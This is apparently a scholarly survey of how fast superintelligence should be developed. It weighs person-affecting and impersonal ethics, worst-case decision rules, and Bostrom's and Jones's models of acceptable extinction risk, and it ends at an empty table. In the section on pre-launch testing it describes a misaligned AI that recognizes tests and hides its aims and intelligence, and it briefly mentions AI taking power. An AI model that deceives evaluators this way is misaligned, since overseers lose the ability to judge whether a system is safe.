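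Most people think the excuse fails. Some person-affecting views, which Thornley calls wide, avoid it by pairing different people across the two outcomes. If parents can have either a child with welfare of 100 or a different child with welfare of 1, a wide view requires them to have the first, while a narrow view permits either. Under a wide view, we can therefore object to the damaged world of 2300 because happier people could have lived instead. We still can't count extinction as a loss to the unborn, because an empty world has nobody to pair them with.

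Two further distinctions affect how fast AI should advance. On an asymmetric view, adding people with bad lives makes the future worse, but adding people with good lives doesn't make it better. A future full of misery would then be a catastrophe, but an empty one would not, apart from the deaths of those now alive. The second distinction is between hard and soft views. Thornley imagines the present generation making its own lives barely worth living to raise the chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, requires this sacrifice even if it raises the chance by only one in a million. Soft views at most permit it, and hard views forbid it. A long delay to AI that deprives present people of cures, purely for the sake of people not yet born, is a milder sacrifice of the same kind.

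Thornley himself rejects person-affecting views. He argues that in imaginary cases where one person splits into two, these views either make the same troubling demands as impersonal views or stop being truly person-affecting.

### Zero years or forty

People who favor speed for the sake of those now alive usually argue from expected benefits. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifies acceleration largely by what he expects it to bring to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. (Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it a good one.)

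Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies an argument of this kind. Without superintelligence, present people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected remaining life would still be 700 years. The expected remaining life stays above 40 years for any risk below about 97 percent.

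Strict maxmin compares only worst cases, so the 1,400 years don't count. In the worst case of acceleration, everyone dies at once, which leaves present people with about zero years. The worst case of plain delay, in which nothing else goes wrong, leaves them with about 40. Maxmin therefore favors delay, however small the chance of disaster. The deaths that happen every day don't change this, because the 40 years already include them.

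Maxmin expected utility can favor either acceleration or delay. If the highest risk in the set of probabilities is 50 percent, it favors acceleration, which gives an expected remaining life of 700 years, compared with 40 under delay. If the set includes the near-certain doom that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it favors delay. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to present lives, the tolerable risk would fall from 97 to 33 percent. Someone who takes both that possibility and a 50 percent risk seriously should delay, because acceleration could then leave people with an expected remaining life of only 30 years.

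The person-affecting case for speed becomes a worst-case argument only if delay can also end in early death for everyone, for example through a war, an engineered pandemic or a rival's AI. Even then, strict maxmin may not favor speed. If the rival's AI is five years away, everyone lives at least five more years under delay, whereas the front-runner's own launch could kill everyone tomorrow. If a pandemic could kill everyone next week, the two options roughly tie. Acceleration has the better worst case only if its own accidents would be less deadly than whatever could happen during the wait, and the hope of a cure for aging does not affect that comparison.

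### What is worst on the impersonal view

Extinction is the obvious candidate for the worst outcome. In one of Thornley's examples, humanity either dies out in a century or stays on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. The longer future contains 10^17 lives, ten million times as many as the shorter one. But both slowing down and speeding up AI could end in extinction, so strict maxmin ranks them equally unless another possible outcome is worse.

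Permanent stagnation is mainly a danger of delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes how a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. People tend to put off unpleasant things, and a government might postpone the launch each time the date came around. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then they would have been replaced by others with the same preference. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that controls the timing. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have no end date.

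For someone who maximizes expected value on the impersonal view, a permanent ban is almost as bad as extinction, because even 10^17 lives on one planet are very few compared with what the galaxies could support. Suppose rushing has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and a pause would cut this to 15 percent but has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. The chance of eventually settling the galaxies is then 80 percent with rushing and 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent with the pause, so rushing has the higher expected value.

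The ban fares differently under maxmin, because maxmin doesn't depend on how much better things could have been. A billion years of ordinary human life is far better than extinction, so a permanent ban can't be the worst case unless it leads to something worse than ordinary life. That could happen if humanity remained exposed to other dangers until one of them killed everyone.

Either slowing down or speeding up AI could lead to lasting tyranny. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus, and that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. The winner of an unrestrained race might use AI to seize power. Total utilitarianism ranks tyranny above extinction if people's lives under it are still worth living, though many people would find that hard to accept. If their lives are worse than not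 existing, tyranny ranks below extinction, and becomes worse the longer it lasts and the more people it includes.

A long future of suffering is therefore the strongest candidate for the worst outcome. It also matters on person-affecting views, because medicine that could give present people 1,400 good years could also keep them alive through 1,400 terrible ones. Immediate death may therefore not be the worst outcome for them.

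### Risk aversion and extinction

If misery on that scale is possible, a cautious person might even prefer extinction. Pettigrew (2022) shows how in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which imagines four futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, for a utility of 10^19. In the worst, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy, for a utility of −10^19. A middling future has a utility of 10^11, and extinction within a century has a utility of 10^4. Pettigrew gives extinction a probability of 1 in 100, the best future 1 in 100,000, the worst 1 in 10 million, and the middling future the remainder.

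A donor can support a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Preventing extinction has a much higher expected utility because the best future is a hundred times as probable as the worst.

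Pettigrew then switches to a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. The weight of an outcome is

R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better).

If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x^1.5, which describes moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a coin flip between 100 new species and none about as much as 35 new species for certain.

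The best future now has a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The worst has a weight of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. Although the worst future is a hundred times less likely than the best, it gets almost five times the weight, and the charity that hastens extinction ranks higher. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He says many people will take it as a sign that something is wrong with the longtermist's values, and he stays agnostic.

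The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, its weight would fall to about half that of the best future, and preventing extinction would be the better choice. Pettigrew finds that preventing extinction is also better at this level of risk aversion if the best future is more than about two and a half times as good as he assumed, as it might be if art and science have value of their own. For more risk-averse people, the best future would have to be even better than that.

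He also argues that people who don't mind risk themselves may have to choose cautiously for others. In his example, a climber leads seven others on a rope and can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. He thinks the leader should turn back if some of them would rather do so, even if most would go on. According to Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks a high degree of risk avoidance should be the default in moral choices, especially those that mainly affect future people.

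In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reject this step. They think a more natural reason to turn back is that the others haven't agreed to a serious risk of harm. They also point out that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Parents might have to choose between two possible children. One would grow up cautious, and could turn out either very happy or very unhappy. The other would grow up bold, and would be certain to have a merely satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would favor the other choice.

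Their most practical reply is that even very risk-averse people have better options than extinction. Reducing the chance of a miserable future does more good if it makes a happy or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely by the same amount. This favors working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Trying to hasten extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. For example, they argue that rushing toward advanced AI might lead to AI taking power from humanity without killing everyone. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives little support to reckless acceleration, even for someone who accepts his numbers.

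An example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh weakens one common argument for delay, which is that waiting gives humanity time to acquire new abilities. They imagine two planets that will both become utopias, with a probability of 70 percent, or both become dystopias. A risk-averse humanity considers this gamble unacceptable. It can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet too. Under Buchak's rule with R(x) = x², ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a second unacceptable gamble. Someone who follows the rule therefore can't assume that keeping options open is the cautious choice.

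### Mixed views and moral uncertainty

Many people care about those now alive and also think human extinction would be terrible. Some philosophers combine the two concerns, and others modify the person-affecting idea. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) argued that people can benefit from being brought into existence. On this view, extinction would deny benefits to a vast number of possible people, which brings his position close to the impersonal one.

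A mixed view that simply adds the two concerns also ends up close to the impersonal one. If all eight billion people alive gained 1,400 years each, the total would be about 10^13 life-years. Thornley's billion-year future, with 70 years per life, contains 7 × 10^18 life-years. Even if a future life-year counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, the future would outweigh the gains to everyone now alive by about 600 to 1. This is why, as Bostrom wrote in a 2003 paper, some mixed views lead to much the same conclusion as standard utilitarianism.

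To avoid this, a mixed view has to limit how much present people can be required to give up for future people, perhaps by treating the claims of existing people as a separate duty that the number of future people can't override. Such a view would still support short pauses that greatly reduce the risk. Extinction would kill present people too, so a one-year pause that lowers the risk by five percentage points is good for them and their descendants. The disagreement is about long delays. Waiting fifty years to remove the last two percentage points of risk looks excellent on the impersonal view, if the wait is safe and really does end, but roughly half of the people now alive would die before it was over.

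People who are unsure which view is right face a similar problem. If they multiply the stakes on each view by their confidence in it, the impersonal view outweighs the other even if they give it only a 1 percent chance of being right. This calculation works only if welfare under different moral theories can be measured on the same scale, which is doubtful.

Bostrom proposed a different method in 2009, a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to a person's confidence in it and bargain. They would have a lot to trade on the pace of AI. The impersonal delegates lose almost nothing from a few years' delay, so they could easily agree to avoid delays that do little for safety. In return, they could ask for a pause when safety research is most productive, with safeguards against the pause becoming permanent. The person-affecting delegates could accept a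 pause of a year or two on those terms, but they would have good reason to vote against a fifty-year pause.

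## Life-expectancy models of when to launch superintelligence

A pause of a year or two might suit people now alive better than a fifty-year pause or none at all, but so far that is only a guess. In a paper released in February 2026, Bostrom tries to calculate the best length. He compares humanity to a heart patient who can put off an operation in case a better surgeon becomes available. Humanity can delay launching superintelligence while researchers make it safer, but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime.

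Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His models maximize expected years of life, so they are not worst-case rules, but they are useful for worst-case reasoning because they show which pessimistic assumptions favor waiting and which favor speed.

### Launching now or never

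The 97 percent limit comes from Bostrom's simplest model, which has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it, and in which a failed launch kills everyone at once. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, the gap between global life expectancy (roughly 73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, they have an average of 1,400 years left, which is 1/0.0007, because everyone would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year.

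With x for the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, which means x < 1/3.

If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to two thirds. These limits apply to a patient who must have the operation today or not at all. Most patients can wait, and the limits can't be used to decide whether they should.

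### Waiting for safer AI

In the second model, the launch can happen at any time t, measured in years from now. The death rate is m0 = 1/40 a year before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p0, and safety work reduces this risk at a continuous rate r. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).) The expected remaining years of life are then

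E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 t))/m0 + exp(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 exp(−rt))/m1.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years of life that follow if it does.

Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the launch risk by enough to make up for the people who die during that year. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile,

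p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and the time it takes to get there,

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If today's risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 20 percent a year. Then r is 0.223 and p* is 0.0243/0.248, or about 10 percent. The risk takes about 7.3 years to fall that far. In the model, about one person in six dies during the wait, but waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,060.

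The best wait depends on the speed of safety progress in a slightly surprising way. With the same 50 percent risk today, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The optimal wait in the model is longest, at a little under ten years, when the risk of disaster falls by about 7 or 8 percent a year. The wait is shorter if progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done, or very slow, because more people then die during a year of waiting than the lower risk at launch saves. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite the 50 percent chance of disaster.

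This matters for anyone who plans for the worst. Suppose a government accepts the 50 percent figure but doesn't know whether safety work will cut the risk by 1 percent a year or by 20. Under maxmin expected utility it plans for 1 percent, because slower progress means a lower life expectancy at every later launch date, and so it launches at once. Now suppose that it trusts the 20 percent rate but thinks today's risk could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. It plans for 80 percent and waits 9.4 years instead of 7.3. Pessimism about safety research therefore favors speed, while pessimism about today's risk favors delay. (A sensible government in the first position might wait a year to see how fast the research goes, but the model has no room for learning.)

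The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but less than 1 percent of people die each year, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 percent during the wait, the same formula gives a wait of about 12 years instead of 7.3, and a launch risk of 3 percent instead of 10. The true wait would be a little under 12 years, because death rates rise as people age.

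### Counting extinctions instead of deaths

Bostrom cites an earlier and simpler model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Bostrom's paper does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Binder's model weighs state risk, which builds up the longer humanity stays at a level of technology, against transition risk, which comes from advancing to a new level. It measures success by whether humanity survives, so ordinary deaths don't count.

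If h is the yearly hazard of some other catastrophe ending civilization, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

exp(−ht) × (1 − p0 exp(−rt)).

The chance of both surviving until launch and launching safely is highest when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r). At that point, another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as another year of background danger would lower the chance of surviving until launch.

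If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is about 1 percent. With the same starting risk and rate of decline, the life-expectancy model gives a wait of 9.4 years, when the launch risk is still 19 percent. The results differ because the two models count different things as losses during the wait.

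A single country may also be in more of a hurry than humanity as a whole. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch superintelligence once the risk from launching it fell below about 9 percent. If researchers published a method that cut this risk from 15 to 5 percent, the government might launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent.

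### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom makes three changes to the life-expectancy model. In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by 20 percent a year, his formulas give the following results, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above:

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 7.3 years | 10% |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 7.8 years | 9% |
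| Life after launch is twice as good | 5.6 years | 14% |
| Extra years matter less (gamma = 0.26) | 6.5 years | 12% |

The first change is a discount rate, which makes later years count for less. It barely affects this example, but it matters much more when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The 97 percent limit in the launch-now-or-never model assumes that the year 3000 counts as much as next year. With the 3 percent discount rate, the limit falls to 44 percent, because the 1,400 years then count for only about 33 and the 40 years for about 18.

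The better life would be after the launch, the more sense it makes to launch early, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely better than life now, the best wait in this example would still be about 4.2 years. People who die in a failed launch miss that life, as do people who die waiting for it, so anyone who wants to reach it has a strong reason to make the launch safer.

A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. When the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

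The last change applies the standard curved utility function to years of life instead of consumption. Bostrom takes the curvature, gamma = 0.26, from studies in health economics. This value fits his observation that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But a person with this gamma would accept the flip if the prize were a life a little over two and a half times as long, and many people would probably refuse that too. With a gamma of 1 or more, the function gives immediate death a utility of minus infinity, which would rule out an immediate launch at any risk above zero. His conclusion that caution doesn't change the overall picture therefore holds for the mild caution found in those studies.

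### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, launch is possible at any time, but full AGI does not exist yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy problems.

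In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists. If the risk is 50 percent when the pause begins, it falls as follows:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Long tail | unlimited | 2% | |

The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which covers the first two parts. With a starting risk of 5 percent it is 3.6 months, and at 80 percent or more it is 6.3 years. Someone who followed this advice with a starting risk of 50 percent would still launch with a 26 percent chance of killing everyone. The best pause depends on how soon progress slows down. If the risk in the third part fell by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best pause would be 4.1 years.

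Sometimes it is also worth reaching AGI sooner. The first 1.3 years of the pause after AGI is built cut the risk by almost half, while the same reduction before AGI exists, at a rate of 5 percent a year, would take nearly 13 years. If AGI would arrive in five years by default and today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If today's risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

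Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a developer should build the system quickly and then launch it carefully. The advice relies on two untested assumptions, that having the real system makes safety work much more productive and that the developer will be able to pause once it has the system. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. A developer three months ahead of its rivals could complete most of the first burst and none of the rest. If it could not pause at all, hurrying would mean launching today at a 50 percent risk instead of in five years at a 39 percent risk.

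Death rates might also change around the time AGI arrives. Systems just short of AGI could raise them by spreading bioweapons or setting off a major war. At a starting risk of 20 percent, a doubled death rate would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. If a breakthrough against aging instead cut the annual death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would lengthen to 6.3 years, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

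### Testing before the launch

A fixed launch date makes little sense if tests can show how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models such testing by assuming that the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. After each test, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

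Such tests are good at picking out terrible systems. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10 or 80 percent, failing one test raises the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 89 percent, and passing one lowers it to 18 percent. If the two possible risks are instead 10 and 20 percent, passing one test lowers the probability of the higher risk only to 47 percent.

Testing leads to earlier launches in some scenarios and later ones in others. In the scenario from the table above, it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. If progress in the third part is 10 percent a year, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but by at most 4 percent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to the crude, infrequent tests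 in his model.

He adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The results must also be accurate, and a capable AI system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Haggstrom raises this possibility in *Full speed ahead!* to dispute a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that everyone in Washington would know if a company had AI equivalent to a country of geniuses. A misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its intelligence. If dangerous systems passed the tests more often than safe ones, a pass would wrongly make decision-makers more confident that a system was safe.

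### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date depends on the person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch, while someone with terminal cancer cannot. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose in a disaster and more to gain from a good outcome. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits to the worse off, would therefore usually choose an earlier date than the dates calculated in the models above.

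How much earlier the best launch date is depends partly on who counts as worse off. Giving more weight to people with few years left, such as the old and sick, favors speed, while giving more weight to people who have lived only a short time favors delay. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose decades, so the best date would be significantly later.

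Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, arguing that people value old age less because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so. Bostrom allows for old people's concern for their descendants but expects it to roughly cancel out, since young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

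### How a pause could backfire

In the models, a single decision-maker can set the launch date. In practice, people would have to bring about a pause through politics. Bostrom lists a dozen ways this could go wrong, besides the danger that a pause becomes permanent or requires a repressive state to enforce.

A pause in AI development that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, people will take their next warning less seriously. Campaigning for a pause could also turn some supporters violent, polarize attitudes toward AI, or make AI companies defensive and lead them to sideline their own safety researchers.

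Others concern what happens during the pause. Development might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Companies might spend their time on paperwork instead of making systems safer. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended, without society having had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

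The dangers differ between kinds of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but could go wrong in more ways. A strictly enforced international ban would do most to stop development from moving elsewhere but would also be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

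One reader of the version on the web forum LessWrong objected that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. This is a fair point about the sudden jump, but a country deciding whether to attempt a pause has to allow for failure. A better complaint is that the list is one-sided. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, or offer a comparable list of ways a rush to AGI could go wrong. He does mention that a campaign for a pause might help even if it failed, for example by attracting money to safety research.

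### Consent and the wish for humanity to continue

Häggström sees the paper as an argument for acceleration, despite its disclaimers. He calls the restriction to people now alive a deniability clause, because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Jan Kulveit predicted in a LessWrong comment that people would quote the paper to support a vague sense that speed is good. Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thought its implications were worth working out because it might be part of a better, more complicated view.

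Kulveit also objected that the paper's use of the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's own preferences. A real heart patient makes the decision and risks only their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should first give informed consent, and he finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit defends the calculation but doesn't show that anyone may act on it. He said that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can ask a doctor about the odds before deciding.

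The critics also doubt that the calculation reflects what people want. Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's remark about the coin flip suggests the same.

Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. A LessWrong reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best date for people now alive is eight months away, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a wait of 11 years, which reduces the risk from about 19 percent to 6. Life expectancy changes slowly near the best date, so a small sacrifice allows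 a wait long enough to make the launch much safer.

Bostrom replied to critics that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view. He had set that analysis aside and might never write it. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if all possible future people counted equally. That may be true, but people who care less about future generations than about themselves can still care enough to wait a decade.

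### Does the 97 percent figure endorse mass death?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the fraction of the population expected to die at launch. The LessWrong reader who had tested the 10 percent sacrifice concluded from this that the launch-now-or-never model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Yet for someone who cares at all about future generations, the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children.

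Bostrom answered that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable would be highly misleading. His later models include considerations that this one leaves out. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery might be wrong for reasons unrelated to its consequences, and that it would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

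The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. If today's risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. The reply seems right. Discounting and caution lower the level of risk that is acceptable in the models, but none of the models counts the end of humanity as a loss beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

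### How quickly longer lives would come

All the models assume that death rates fall to those of a 20-year-old as soon as a launch succeeds. Critics called the resulting life expectancy of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy could rise even at high risk. The number affects the timing less than the critics supposed. In the example with a 50 percent risk that falls by 20 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the best wait only from 7.3 to 7.2 years.

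A delay between the launch and the new medicine also makes little difference to the best launch date. If death rates took 20 years to fall after a successful launch, the best wait before launching would be 7.4 years. People would face those 20 years whenever the launch happened. But the delay would matter a great deal to the old and sick, who have the strongest reasons to want an early launch and might not live to benefit from it.

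The size of the benefit matters more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be about 12 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3 percent. Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for speed. A reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such progress is, although such progress could change the best date by decades. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, and he counted that as another reason to pause late.

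The models also assume that everyone gets the treatments. If one person in ten got them and the rest lived as long as they do now, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the best wait would be 8.3 years. If only a few thousand billionaires got them, the average would hardly rise above 40, and almost no risk of extinction would be worth taking.

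## Growth models of how much extinction risk the gains can justify

The life-expectancy models measure how much longer people might live thanks to AI. Economists have asked a similar question about wealth, namely how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting if AI could make everyone far richer. The best-known attempt to answer it is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which Charles Jones of Stanford first released as a working paper (Jones, 2023).

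### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner with an AI system that makes consumption grow by g = 10 percent a year and has a δ = 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. Consumption per person then rises from c0 to c = c0 × exp(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is exp(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, as soon as the planner picks T. Survivors consume the same amount forever after, with no further growth or danger. Death counts as zero utility, so the planner maximizes

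exp(−δT) × u(c).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

Another year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c), which is everything that life is worth. It also raises consumption by the fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep going while the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when they are equal:

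δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Policymakers in the United States value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that person has left to live, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. So v starts at about 6, and the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10/1 = 10.

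As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on gamma. If today's consumption is 1 and v starts at 6, the standard utility function gives:

- For gamma = 1 (log utility), v = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent.
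- For gamma = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7 = 1.57. That takes 4.5 years.
- For gamma = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5, which reaches 10 when c = 1.27. That takes 2.4 years.

These results agree with the paper's own table:

| Gamma | Consumption at the end | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 times today's | 40.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

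The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a gain three times as large as the growth in US output per person since 1870, which was about 18-fold.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of the three gammas. The dividing line is a yearly risk of 10/6 percent, or about 1.7 percent. Jones says both risk figures are completely made up. A planner who follows maxmin expected utility and thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1 to 2 percent would plan for 2 percent and leave the AI off.

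People with different incomes would also choose differently. With gamma = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and would start the AI only if the risk was below about 0.8 percent.

The planner loses nothing by waiting in this model, because the AI is equally good and equally dangerous whenever it is started. Stopping is also perfectly safe, since only running the AI can kill anyone. A planner using plain maxmin would therefore never run it, whatever the growth rate, just as the cook using that rule left the egg in the carton.

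### Infinite consumption

Jones's second model is about a single choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time chance of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if it goes well).

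He also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. Its value depends on whether utility has an upper limit. With gamma = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so life today is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. If life would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the planner should accept a risk of at most 1/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. With gamma = 3, life can be worth at most 6.5, and the maximum acceptable risk is 2.6 percent.

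With a gamma of 1 or less there is no such limit, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and he notes that much of the economic literature uses a gamma above 1. His results for the highest acceptable risk, with 1.01 standing in for log utility, are:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
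|---|---|---|---|---|
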